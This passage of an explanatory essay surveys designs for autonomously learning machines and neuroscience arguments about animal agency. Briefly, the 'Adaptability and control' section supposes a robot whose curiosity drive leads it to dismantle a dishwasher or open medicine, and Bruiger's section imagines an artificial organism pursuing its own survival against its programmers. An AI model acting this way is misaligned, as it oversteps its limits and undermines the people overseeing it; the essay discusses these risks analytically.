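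The design's most useful contribution is probably a world model, which predicts what will happen next, including the results of the agent's own actions. The idea is old. *Business World Model* (2026) traces learned versions to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1990 work and Sutton's 1991 Dyna, which learned a model from experience and then used it to plan with simulated experience.

An agent with a world model can plan as follows:

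1. It takes the current state and a possible action, and the model predicts the next state and the reward.
2. It feeds the predicted state back into the model with another action, and continues for several steps.
3. It adds up the discounted rewards for each imagined sequence and carries out the first action of the best one.
4. It compares the result with the prediction and corrects the model.

MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, plans with a model it has learned instead of rules its developers supplied. Dreamer, another reinforcement-learning system, improves its policy by practising inside its learned model. Dupoux and colleagues say that both play games at a superhuman level, but that researchers are still working to extend the approach to more complex environments.

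V-JEPA learns from video by predicting an abstract description of the missing part instead of every pixel, so it does not have to model details such as the exact flicker of each leaf. The paper cites evidence that this approach helps with physics and transfers quickly to robots. LeCun co-authored V-JEPA, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

A model trained only on observations may still be little use for choosing actions. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that a predictor which ignores the action being considered has an error it cannot remove. Suppose that half the people in a set of videos tilt a jug gently and spill 10% of the time, while the other half tilt it sharply and spill 50% of the time. A model given only images of the jug before the tilt will predict a 30% chance of a spill.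 This is right on average but wrong by 20 percentage points for either action, and more videos of the same kind would not reduce the error.

Including the action may not be enough either. If people tilt sharply only when the jug is nearly empty, the videos could make a sharp tilt look safe. An agent that tilts full and empty jugs itself can find out when a sharp tilt is safe.

### Curiosity and better data

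An agent with nothing to gain from exploring may stick with the first method that works. Researchers can add intrinsic motivation, which is reward generated inside the learner. The simplest version pays the agent for surprise:

r_curiosity = the size of System A's prediction error

This sends the agent towards things it does not understand. It also has an obvious flaw, since the agent could sit in front of a television showing random static and be surprised for ever. A reward for progress avoids this:

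r_progress = prediction error before practice − prediction error after practice

If practice reduces a child's error in predicting a jar lid from 0.8 to 0.3, while her error for static stays at 0.9, she gets a reward of 0.5 for the lid and none for the static. Once she can predict the lid perfectly, she gets no more reward for it and moves on. Measuring progress reliably is harder than this example suggests, because the agent has to compare errors on similar situations over time. Dupoux and colleagues report that researchers have applied curiosity rewards to video games, but that uses in robotics remain limited.

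System B helps System A in return by producing better data. The agent can turn its head to get a more informative view, or prod an object to see whether it moves. Sometimes useful data are a by-product of pursuing another goal, as when a child trying to get jam out of a jar learns about lids, glass and friction.

### Imitation across two bodies

When the child watches her father, she sees the jar and his hands from across the table, but not the commands his brain sends to his muscles. Even if she could see them, they would be of little use, because her hands are smaller and weaker. Researchers call the task of converting another body's movements into one's own the retargeting problem.

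Dupoux and colleagues describe imitation as a combination of several kinds of learning. A child first plays with objects on her own. System B produces actions, and System A learns the effect of each. She then watches other people. System A now receives only a series of states, so it has to infer "latent actions", hidden causes that would explain each change of state. Finally, System A maps what she saw from the outside onto what she would see and do herself, and System B practises until the result is right.

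The child can make the mapping in two ways. In goal imitation, she tries to reproduce the change in the world. Her father took the lid off the jar, so she looks for any action that her own model predicts will take it off, such as holding the jar between her knees and using both hands. In action imitation, she learns which of her movements matches each of his, such as which movement of her wrist matches the turn of his. Goal imitation works better when bodies differ, but it does not help with a dance or a ritual, where she has to learn the movement itself.

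Robotics teams often avoid retargeting by using teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot while a computer records the motor commands, so the recordings don't have to be translated from human movements. But somebody has to make new recordings for each skill, and the trained robot tends to be limited to the speed and agility of remote control. Some teams now train first on videos of people and infer latent actions, which reduces the need for teleoperation but doesn't eliminate it. A robot that handled retargeting by itself could learn from ordinary videos.

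Predicting the outcome before copying the movement is, on its own, still imitation. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* shows that for any controller that predicts a future and then infers a matching action, there is a direct policy with exactly the same behaviour. The advantage comes from using the model to compare actions and choose the better one, which System B does.

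### System M: choosing how to learn

The child has to stop watching at some point and try. If she fails, she may watch again, ask for help or give up. In the design, System M controls these changes. It monitors a few summary signals and uses them to connect or disconnect the other parts. It does not process images or move muscles itself, much as the control software of a computer network directs traffic without reading the messages.

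Dupoux and colleagues write this as a policy, π(a^m | s^m), where s^m stands for the internal signals and a^m for the settings. They sort the signals into three groups. Epistemic signals describe the state of the learner's knowledge, such as its uncertainty or prediction error. Species-specific signals come from built-in detectors for stimuli such as faces, direct gaze or approaching objects. Somatic signals come from the body and include pain, hunger and tiredness.

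The settings determine what data each system receives, whether it is learning or only running, how strongly it learns, and whether its input comes from the senses or from a store of past episodes. In the jar example, System M might behave like this:

| Signal | Type | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The father looks at the child and speaks in a high voice | Species-specific | Attend to him and learn more strongly from what he does |
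| The lid moves in an unexpected way | Epistemic | Learn more strongly and switch to exploring |
| The movement has become reliable | Epistemic | Carry it out without planning |
| The lid pinches a finger | Somatic | Drop the plan, learn from this one event and replay it later |
| The child falls asleep | Somatic | Cut off the senses and muscles, and replay the day's episodes through Systems A and B |

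Each response has some basis in studies of people or animals. For instance, rats replay recent routes in their brains when they pause or sleep, usually much faster than they ran them. System M could produce something similar by feeding memories to Systems A and B and sending the resulting actions to the world model instead of the muscles. The learner could then improve by learning from imagined attempts that succeeded.

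### Whether to build the controller in

Systems A and B change throughout the machine's life, but Dupoux and colleagues want to fix the core of System M in advance. They propose a built-in table that determines when the machine explores, plans or acts. They admit that this "may seem a bit extreme", since people pick up new learning strategies from their culture, for example at school.

Their reply is that a fixed controller can still support advanced ways of learning. If System M always prioritizes a trusted teacher, the learner can absorb whatever the teacher offers, including advice on how to study. They also note that many of the signals are simple to compute. Infants' preference for faces, they say, amounts to a preference for a dark T shape on a light background. Evolution, or a simulation of it, could plausibly find rules this simple. Hardwiring also avoids a regress, because a controller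 that learned during its life would need something to control its learning.

*Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026), a dissertation, argues instead that this kind of control should itself be a skill that improves with practice. A student may discover that she is overconfident in algebra and start checking her answers. A fixed rule such as "check when unsure" would not help her, because she feels sure. System M has the same weakness if its uncertainty signal is wrong. The dissertation concedes that current language models cannot refine such strategies over time without people, so it identifies a gap but does not show that a learned controller would fill it.

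*When to Plan* (2026) gives a small working example of a learned controller, which decides when an agent should react immediately and when it should stop and plan. The controller adjusted as the agent's quick reactions improved during training, though a fixed rule based on an accurate confidence signal might have done the same. The method also assumes a perfect world model and uses hand-designed signals, so the controller did not have to do the hardest parts of System M's job.

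### One life inside many

The three systems depend on one another from the beginning. System A needs the data that System B's actions produce, System B needs System A's description of the world, and System M needs sensible error signals from both. Animals do not face this problem from scratch because they inherit a partly organised nervous system. Dupoux and colleagues propose to give machines a similar start through two nested loops:

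φ_next = arg min over φ of F(A_0 … A_K, B_0 … B_K)

where A_0, B_0, M = Init(φ)

and A_(i+1), B_(i+1) = Update(M, A_i, B_i, Env)

Init uses φ, which works like a genome, to build a newborn agent with starting versions of Systems A and B and a finished System M. In the inner loop, the agent lives in an environment, Env, and updates A and B K times under M's control. M has no index because it doesn't change during a life. The outer loop scores the whole life with a function F, where lower is better, and adjusts φ for the next generation.

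In the jar example, F might be the average number of attempts the agent needed to open fifty kinds of container. A genome that made its agents watch first and then practise would probably score better than one that made them pull at random, so the outer loop would favour it.

In a sense, research teams already run the outer loop when they try a training method, see how the model turns out and publish the result. The proposal would automate much of that search, but people would still build the environments and write F, so they would control what counts as success.

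The outer loop could require a lot of computation, because an entire life gives it only one data point. Dupoux and colleagues expect it to need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of data points. A million lives of a million steps each is 10^12 steps, which would take about 12 days at a million steps a second, or about three years at ten thousand steps a second.

A million steps is also a short life, since an agent that acts ten times a second would take them in 28 hours. An agent that lived for a year and was awake for 12 hours a day would take about 160 million steps, and the faster simulator would need five years to run a million such lives. Developers could shorten the wait by running many lives at once, but the total computation would be the same. They could not run all the lives at once, because each generation depends on the scores of the one before.

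The simulator would have to be realistic as well as fast. It would need sights and sounds for System A, objects to handle for System B, and changing conditions that make switching useful for System M. Other agents are especially difficult to simulate on this scale, but a learner is unlikely to evolve to trust teachers if its world has none. The paper suggests starting with simple, predictable environments and gradually making them more varied, so that the three systems can develop together. It also suggests making learning within each life more efficient, since any gain would apply to every life the outer loop runs.

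### Partial versions

Dupoux and colleagues call the design a blueprint and think that fully autonomous systems with broad abilities are "probably decades away". Researchers who expect faster progress would dispute that estimate. Dupoux and colleagues list existing methods that perform some of System M's functions. In prioritised experience replay, for example, an agent revisits the past experiences that it predicted least accurately. They regard recent methods that let models adapt while in use as small variations on a rigid system.

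LeCun had already sketched a six-module design in 2022. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes each module as differentiable, which means it is possible to calculate during training how a small change in one part would affect the final error. One module, the configurator, adjusts the others for the task at hand and is a clear forerunner of System M.

*AI Training Manager* (2026) automates another part of the job. It monitors a training run and makes corrections within set limits, as an engineer might after looking at the error curves.

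Some newer projects claim a direct link to the March 2026 paper, but these claims should be treated with caution. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) presents the WatcherComponent, part of its agent software, as a "concrete instantiation" of System M. It also matches Systems A and B to the software's fast and deep modes of processing. This is close to the comparison with fast and slow thinking that Dupoux and colleagues reject.

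Ganguli (2026), in *TFGN*, claims to have built the first version of Systems A and M at the scale of a large language model. The model has about 398 million weights, which is small by current standards. Ganguli trained it on a billion tokens each of prose, Python code and mathematics, in that order, and added a controller that used the network's internal signals to strengthen or weaken its updates.

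Ganguli measured forgetting by how much worse the model became at predicting the earlier material. With the controller, it became about 1.1% worse on average. The headline figure of an 81% reduction in forgetting is relative to an older version of the system, which became 6.0% worse. The reduction is 71% relative to the same system without the controller, which became 3.9% worse. That would still be a large improvement, but Ganguli is an independent researcher who has withheld the mechanism, so others cannot check the result from the paper.

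Even if the result holds, it covers only a small part of the design. Ganguli's System A predicts the network's own internal state, whereas the original System A learns about the world. Ganguli's version has no System B. The model learned to protect old knowledge, but a person chose all of its training text.

### How to test such a machine

Dupoux and colleagues suggest testing each system separately and then the whole agent. To test the whole agent, they would compare how many attempts machines and people each need to learn a new video game, or how many hours of speech each needs to learn a language as well as a child does.

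Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that these tests could not show whether a machine learns autonomously. A system might master a new game in ten attempts because its developers had trained it on thousands of similar games. This is a good objection, and Chollet raised much the same one about high scores.

Kalaitzidis proposes three practical remedies. Testers could use conditions that earlier training could not have covered. They could interrupt the feedback an agent receives from its actions and see whether its learning suffers. They could also compare an agent that selects its own data with a copy whose data is selected by an outside program. If the two behave alike, there is little evidence that the agent's own choices matter.

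Other parts of his critique are less convincing. Kalaitzidis says that System B learns from stored experience without real-time feedback from its surroundings, but the inner loop updates both systems as the agent interacts with its environment. He also objects that the agent can only select from a stream of sensations fixed in advance. This would apply to a program that picks clips from a video library, but the design allows for a robot that picks up a jar and turns it over, changing what it senses. He is right that System M cannot revise its own rules, which Dupoux and colleagues chose deliberately.

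### Adaptability and control

A machine that keeps learning may gain abilities that its safety tests didn't cover, as Yejin Choi feared. A household robot might pass the tests, teach itself to open jars, and then use the same skill to open a bottle of medicine in front of a child. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between adaptability and controllability. They suggest that people may need to audit System M and be able to constrain it or step in.

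A fixed System M would make this easier, since auditors could examine one table of rules that stays the same for the machine's whole life. They might find a rule that sends the robot exploring whenever it is uncertain, and forbid exploration near medicine. But what the robot has learned is stored in Systems A and B, which change every day. If System A mistakes the medicine bottle for a jam jar, the ban will not apply.

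Internal rewards create a further risk. Evolution selected animals for reproduction, but animals act on more immediate signals such as pleasure, curiosity and play. These signals can stop serving the purpose they evolved for, as happens in addiction. Dupoux and colleagues expect that machines with similar signals could have similar problems. A robot rewarded for learning progress might take apart the dishwasher because it would learn more that way than by washing the dishes. They add that if the machines' signals worked like pain or fear, people would also have to ask whether the machines had moral status.

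LeCun presented his 2022 design as a way to build AI that was "controllable and steerable". In a related criticism, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that this is possible only if somebody solves a hard problem with the Intrinsic Cost module, which supplies the machine's basic drives. In the 2026 design, people would not have to write every drive by hand, because the outer loop could find drives that lead to good scores. But a drive that leads to good scores in the simulator may cause unwanted behavior in a real kitchen, so auditors would have to examine the evolved drives as well as the goal that people wrote.

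## The view that animal agency is harder to reproduce than it looks

Dupoux and colleagues hope that a simulated evolution could find the drives their machine would need, but some neuroscientists think AI researchers underestimate how much real evolution accomplished. A mouse that raids a pantry night after night finds food, avoids the cat, remembers the way home and changes its route when somebody moves the cereal, all without help. In these neuroscientists' view, such purposeful behavior may be hard to add even to a machine that already sees, talks and plans, though it looks basic because all animals have it.

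*NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, argues that animal agency is harder to reproduce than it looks. It relies mainly on a comparison with vision, which also looked easy to build until researchers tried.

### The comparison with vision

In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that the visual part of a mammal's brain works in stages. "Simple" cells respond to edges at a particular angle, and "complex" cells combine this information over a larger area. Researchers inspired by this work expected later stages to detect more and more elaborate things, up to "grandmother cells" that each respond to one person. It seemed that they could understand vision just by working out what each stage detects.

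Computer scientists tried to build machine vision in a similar way. They divided the problem into subtasks, such as finding edges, working out an object's shape from its shading, and tracking motion, and planned to combine the solutions. According to The Transmitter, progress was slow for decades. A change in lighting or a partly hidden object could make a program fail.

Edge detection shows why the pieces didn't work together. An edge detector marks places where brightness changes sharply. A shadow across a table also produces a sharp change, while the rim of a white cup on a white cloth produces hardly any. The edges were supposed to reveal the cup, but to tell which edges belong to it, it helps to know already that a cup is there.

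The Transmitter essay predicts that researchers will have the same experience with agency, because the hardest part may be how many competing objectives work together to produce behaviour. In its view, neuroscientists who have mapped circuits for fighting and mating would be disappointed if they thought they nearly understood purposeful behaviour, as would engineers who expected to get it by connecting modules for perception, planning and action.

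It also mentions jobs that AI systems could not yet do, including cleaning a house, running a laboratory and submitting a grant proposal through a government website. The last example is probably out of date, since agents now carry out much longer tasks on computers.

### Moravec's paradox

In the late 1980s the computer scientist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests and checkers fairly easily, but nobody could give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive things and move around. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

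Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. The parts of the brain that handle perception and movement contain what he called a billion years of experience of the world, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He concluded that reasoning isn't especially difficult and only seems so because people are new to it. Recognising a cup seems easy because we don't notice how much work the brain does.

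In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues from evolutionary history that the gap between a mouse and a person may be smaller than the gap between AI and a mouse. The vertebrates of 500 million years ago may have been about as clever as a shark, and the basic layout of the neocortex (the outer part of a mammal's brain) was in place about 100 million years ago. Modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, and no one has found fundamentally new machinery in their brains.

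Evolutionary age is only a rough guide to difficulty, though. Vertebrates existed for hundreds of millions of years before humans developed algebra, which could equally mean that abstract thought is very hard to evolve.

Events since 2019 have given the argument mixed support. Zador wrote that year that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. Language models have since become fluent and solved difficult mathematics problems, while The Transmitter still rates a mouse in a pantry as far more capable than the most sophisticated robots. This order of progress fits Moravec's paradox, but it fits less well with his further claim that reasoning works only because older knowledge of perception and movement supports it. Perhaps language models picked up enough of that knowledge from text, since the people who wrote the text had bodies.

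### Several drives in one animal

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections between them, and it can follow a chemical trail. To do this, it would be enough to keep going while the smell gets stronger and turn when it fades. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Zador writes that even the simplest animals live autonomously for years. This worm lives for only a few weeks, but it does survive on its own with a tiny nervous system.

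An agent with one drive and one rule is easy to program, but most animals have several drives that conflict. Suppose a mouse scores each option and picks the highest. Drinking scores 5 times its thirst, which runs from 0 to 1. Exploring always scores 2. Hiding scores 10 times the chance that an owl is near. If there is no chance of an owl and thirst is 0.2, drinking scores 1, so the mouse explores. If thirst rises to 0.8, drinking scores 4, so it goes to drink.

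The path crosses open ground, where the mouse estimates the chance of an owl at 0.45. Hiding now scores 4.5, so the mouse runs back under cover. There its estimate drops to 0.35, hiding scores 3.5, and the mouse sets off again. It will go back and forth until its thirst passes 0.9.

The mouse behaves absurdly even though every score in this example is reasonable. If its programmer added a rule that it must finish whatever it starts, it would keep walking even when an owl really did appear. A real mouse has many more drives than these three, and it has to stick to a plan but also know when to drop it.

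### Mice in a labyrinth

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured how mice behave when nobody trains or handles them. They connected a cage to a dark maze by a short tunnel and left each mouse alone there for seven hours at night. The entrance corridor split in two at a T-junction, each branch split again, and so on through six levels, which made 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. One dead end had a port that released a drop of water when the mouse poked it, then shut off for 90 seconds. Ten of the 20 mice were thirsty and could drink only there. The other ten had water in the cage and got none in the maze.

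All ten thirsty mice found the port within about 33 minutes, and after about ten drinks they could usually reach it efficiently. The direct route requires the right choice at six junctions, with three options at each, including turning back. That is 6 × log₂ 3, or about 9.5 bits of information. A mouse that chose at random would take the direct route about once in 729 tries.

Mice learn many standard laboratory tasks much more slowly. In one, a mouse must turn a small steering wheel to the right when a light appears on its left, and to the left when the light appears on its right. Mice need about 10,000 attempts over three to six weeks to learn this single bit of information, and even then their accuracy is only about two-thirds of the way from guessing to perfect.

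Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that mice learned about 6,000 times faster in a maze than in a task with a steering wheel. That figure compares hours spent in the maze with calendar weeks for the wheel task, so counting rewards is fairer. The difference is still 5,000-fold, because a mouse may need 5,000 rewards to learn one bit in the wheel task and needs about ten to learn ten bits in the maze. Mice burrow in nature, so a maze of tunnels suits them. How fast an animal learns one task is therefore poor evidence of how fast it learns in general, which matters when comparing animals with machines.

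Some of the mice also improved suddenly. One found the port after 75 seconds. After 23 minutes it suddenly began drinking five times as often, and about 11 minutes later it began to take long direct routes to the port from all over the maze. At least five of the ten thirsty mice showed a sudden improvement of this kind. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a policy slightly after each reward, so Rosenberg and colleagues see these sudden improvements as a challenge to its standard models.

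Mice can reuse what they learn when a maze's layout changes. In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, eight mice learned four maze layouts in turn and wasted fewer steps in each as they gained experience. They had already learned in earlier training that a cue signalled a reward.

Some of the maze behaviour turned out to be simpler than it looked. A typical mouse saw half of the dead ends in roughly 80 visits, compared with 32 for a perfect searcher and about 140 for one that turned at random. Searching nearly this well doesn't require remembering the places already visited. A simulated walker that remembered only its last move and had four simple turning preferences, such as going forward instead of back and alternating left and right, was about 87% as efficient as the mice. A programmer could copy these preferences in a few lines of code,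 and they may be inborn, since they were almost identical in all the mice that explored the maze.

### Thirst, fear and curiosity

The thirsty mice spent 84% of their time in the maze exploring. After a drink they usually went back to exploring, even though the port would release more water within 90 seconds. The mice that got no water from the maze still spent nearly half the night in it.

Mice were most likely to go back into the maze during their first minute in the cage. This doesn't fit the theory that curiosity is like hunger, a need that grows until the animal satisfies it. Under that theory, a mouse would be least interested in the maze just after leaving it. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that a mouse may briefly check that the way home is still open before it carries on exploring, which would mean that both caution and curiosity drove its behavior.

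Fear can also suppress exploration. The average mouse was spending half its time in the maze within about four minutes of first entering it, but in another team's experiment, mice in an exposed arena took several hours to complete one walk around the edge.

Curiosity can compete with fear, but it can also help an animal escape danger. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* reports that mice in a new arena learned the shortest route to shelter while exploring, before anything had threatened them. They had to learn the layout, but not which kind of escape route was better. Making a machine less curious so that it is more cautious might therefore make it worse at escaping.

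These observations support The Transmitter's point that an animal's objectives interact. They do not show how the brain resolves conflicts between those objectives, because Rosenberg and colleagues tracked only the mice's movements, not their neural activity.

### What animals inherit

Zador argues that most animal behaviour doesn't come from learning. Spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. When mothers of one species raise pups of the other, the pups still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

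Zador illustrates the advantage of inborn skill with two species that are otherwise equal. One is 98% competent at birth, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. The first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive that month. Like Chollet, Zador accepts that animals must learn whatever changes too fast for evolution, such as where the fruit is this year.

Genes cannot simply list the connections in a large brain, however. Zador compares how much information the human genome can hold with how much a full wiring diagram would need:

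1. The genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, which takes 2 bits, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes.
2. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, which makes 10^14 connections.
3. To say which neuron a connection leads to, one must pick out one neuron in 10^11. That takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits.
4. The full list therefore needs 37 × 10^14, or 3.7 × 10^15 bits.

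The list is about 600,000 times too big for the genome, slightly less than the "six orders of magnitude" that Zador states. He calls this gap the genomic bottleneck. The worm's wiring, by contrast, would fit in its genome. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a table showing whether each possible pair of the worm's 302 neurons is connected needs only about 90,000 bits.

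| | Worm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Letters in the genome | 10^8 | 3 × 10^9 |
| Most it can hold, in bits | 2 × 10^8 | 6 × 10^9 |
| Neurons | 302 | about 10^11 |
| Bits for a full wiring diagram | about 9 × 10^4 | about 3.7 × 10^15 |
| Wiring diagram ÷ genome | about 0.0005 | about 600,000 |

Zador concludes that the genome must contain rules for growing a brain. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire up a grid of any size. We can't infer from the calculation alone how much behaviour is inborn, because learning could also supply the missing detail. The evidence for inborn behaviour comes from the spiders, colts and deer mice.

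The result could encourage engineers, because the human genome is about average in size for a mammal, so whatever a mouse inherits probably fits on a cheap memory stick. It could also discourage them, because even short instructions can be very hard to find. Zador estimates that evolution tested its instructions on countless quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years.

He also suggests that training a neural network might as well be called "supervised evolution", since it has to achieve what both evolution and a lifetime's learning achieve in an animal. This helps defenders of today's AI, because a fair comparison between a language model and a child would then have to count the experience of all the child's ancestors as well as her own.

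### An artificial genome

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether a small set of rules can produce a network that works from the start. They used a handwritten-digit recognition network with 636,010 parameters. A second network, with 1,973 parameters, acted as its genome. The small network took the labels of any two units in the large one and produced the weight of the connection between them.

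The researchers trained the large network briefly and fitted the small network, the "genome", to the resulting weights. They then used the small network to generate a new large one, and repeated the cycle 500 times. Before any training of its own, the final "newborn" network recognised 94% of digits it had never seen. Full training brings such a network to about 98%. With a genome of only 613 parameters, the newborn network still recognised 79%.

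In tests with a simulated running animal, networks that learned from scratch often found odd ways to move it forward, such as sliding it along on its back, while networks grown from a genome made it run normally. When the experimenters raised gravity by 50%, the genome-grown networks also adapted faster than ordinary trained networks, which first had to unlearn their odd movements.

The experiments only partly support Zador's 2019 claim that inherited wiring lets animals learn very rapidly. On a set of colour photographs, the newborn networks started at a higher level but improved at the same rate as any other network. They learned faster in some tests where the task changed. The small network got its rules from large networks that had already learned the task, whereas real genes cannot copy what a parent has learned. The experiments therefore show that a short genome can hold a skill, but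 they do not show how evolution would find such a genome.

### Learning and steering

If a genome cannot list a brain's connections, it might specify what the brain should be driven to learn. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience and AI researcher, has argued since 2016 that evolution built many specialised cost functions. A cost function measures how badly a learner is doing, and training is meant to reduce it. Different cost functions would train different parts of the brain on what a species needs to know. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, he connects this idea with a theory by Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety.

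Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, produces little of use at first and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and evolution fixed most of its rules in advance. It supplies reflexes and rewards and, like System M in Dupoux and colleagues' design, influences when learning happens. The learning subsystems of beavers and squirrels are built in much the same way, but a beaver's steering subsystem might reward it for picking up sticks, while a young squirrel's might draw its attention to acorns.

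Marblestone points out that a single overall reward, such as survival, comes far too late to teach an animal how to balance drinking, hiding and exploring, since an animal that learned only from dying would learn nothing. Evolution therefore added earlier rewards for food, warmth, play, exploration and company. Instead of relying on one overall reward, a developer would have to find equivalents of these earlier ones that lead a machine to the behaviour they want.

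The theory has to explain how fixed rules can apply to things that evolution never saw. People feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a colleague, but no gene contains the concept of a colleague. Byrnes proposes circuits called Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. A mouse might learn to fear the bell on a cat's collar like this:

1. The cat pounces. Its looming shape sets off an inborn fear reaction in the steering subsystem.
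2. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem, including some that respond to the bell, and tries to predict the reaction.
3. The bell neurons turn out to be good predictors, so their connections to the Assessor grow stronger. Connections from unhelpful neurons weaken.
4. The next time the bell rings, the Assessor predicts fear before the cat is in sight, and the steering subsystem can respond to that prediction.

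The steering subsystem needs no concept of a bell. Byrnes thinks a brain may have hundreds or thousands of these Assessors, for reactions such as crying, laughing and getting goosebumps.

Marblestone cites several findings that fit the theory. A 2023 study of mouse brains found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect evolution to have put specialised rules. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send different signals to different parts of the fly's learning centre. Young songbirds compare their singing with a memory of an older bird's song, and their dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to that song. When a bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, so it performs the song instead of correcting it.

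None of these findings tests Thought Assessors directly. Marblestone admits that the theory's biology and algorithms are not fully worked out, and he thinks checking it would take very large brain-mapping projects.

In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) used a three-dimensional labyrinth to test mutant mice that lack both structures. The mutants explored less efficiently and started learning later, but they learned the route, applied it to similar problems and remembered it for weeks. The neocortex and hippocampus are two of the four main parts of Byrnes's learning subsystem. The other two, the cerebellum and striatum, might be enough for this task, and brains that develop without a neocortex may organise themselves differently, so the result doesn't refute him. But it suggests that copying the neocortex is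 not the obvious first step in building an artificial mouse.

### The claim that only organisms can be agents

Johannes Jaeger, a philosopher who studies the differences between organisms and machines, disagrees with The Transmitter, Zador and Byrnes, who all treat agency as something engineers could build if they understood it better. In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), he claims that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and won't become so. In *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, an interview on the Brain Inspired podcast, he treats the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between living things and AI. On this view, an algorithm can work on a problem that somebody has defined for it, but agency is not a kind of computation, so better algorithms would only imitate it more closely.

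In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) argues that things matter to organisms and not to machines because organisms must maintain themselves to survive. An organism is autopoietic: its main product is its own body, which it constantly rebuilds. It depends on its surroundings to do this and will die if it fails. In Bruiger's view, a robot with a body and sensors still lacks this dependence, and any intelligence it has belongs to its makers.

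Bruiger adds that an organism maintains itself and so does each of its cells, whereas a machine might be able to repair itself but its parts could not repair themselves. Although Jaeger's title seems to rule out an artificial organism, Bruiger does not, but he doubts that building one would be feasible or wise. Its goals would concern its own survival and could conflict with those of its programmers. Engineers who pursued ever more automation to gain control might lose it.

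Evidence bears differently on the claim that agency is very difficult to build and the claim that it is impossible for a machine. Suppose a robot ran a household for ten years, noticing what needed doing and adjusting its plans as the children grew up. The problem described in The Transmitter would then have been solved, but Jaeger could still call the robot's behavior mimicry, because the robot would not maintain itself as an organism does. If robots keep failing at housework, that will not show that agency requires life either.

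Chai and Railton, who define agency by what a system can do, would count such a robot as an agent. They argue that simple agency must have evolved from parts that were not agents, and that it survived because it helped organisms stay alive and reproduce. This explains why agency first appeared in organisms without implying that it can exist only in them. Bruiger can reply that a robot's goals are not really its own. That question matters for responsibility and moral status, but no one needs to settle it to judge whether a machine could run a laboratory.

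### How far the analogy with vision holds

Researchers did eventually build machine vision that worked. The Transmitter acknowledges this but leaves open how much it taught anyone about seeing. To build it, they trained large neural networks on huge collections of labelled pictures, and the networks learned to detect edges and other features without anyone programming them to. This matters a good deal for the analogy, because researchers didn't first have to understand how the brain combines the stages of vision.

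The history of computer vision therefore supports the essay's warning about assembling modules by hand, but it weakens the case that engineers will need to learn from animals. If agency follows the same course to the end, a very large training run could be the solution.

Neuroscience did help with vision. The structure of the visual cortex partly inspired convolutional networks, which search for the same small patterns in every part of an image and so can recognise a cat wherever it appears. Marblestone gives another example from 2013, when DeepMind built a program that learned Atari games with methods resembling memory replay and dopamine signals in the brain. But he says neuroscience had little influence on the transformer, the type of network behind language models. By around 2020 many AI researchers had accepted what Sutton calls the "bitter lesson", that simple general methods with a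 lot of computing power beat hand-crafted details. An opposing essay, *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, predicts that AI will continue to move away from neuroscience, according to a summary on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page.

Language is another precedent. Chai and Railton recall that many theorists in the 1960s thought only inborn rules, such as a universal grammar, could explain how people produce and understand endless new sentences. Language models later learned to write fluently from text alone, without a built-in grammar and without learning language the way children do.

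Agency may be harder to produce through large-scale training than image recognition or language. When a network classifies a labelled photograph, its answer can be checked immediately. If a household robot ignores a small leak in March, the ceiling may not collapse until June, after the robot has made thousands of other decisions, which makes the mistake hard to trace. The internet also contains billions of pictures and pages of text, but few complete records of what somebody wanted, noticed and decided over a year.

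Engineers may not have to reproduce animal agency. By analogy, airplanes are very different from birds but fly faster and farther. Zador replies that an airplane cannot dive into water for a fish or swoop silently from a tree onto a mouse. He thinks people want a similarly specialised set of human abilities from AI, which only a machine built like a brain could provide.

This argument is convincing if the aim is to match everything a person or a mouse can do, but most employers would accept a machine that does less. A machine that runs a laboratory does not need to find a mate or avoid predators, and it can ask someone when it is unsure. It would have fewer drives to balance than a mouse, but it would still have to decide when to finish an experiment, when to stop and protect the equipment, and when an odd result is worth a week of investigation.

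## The view that current methods, or small additions to them, will be enough

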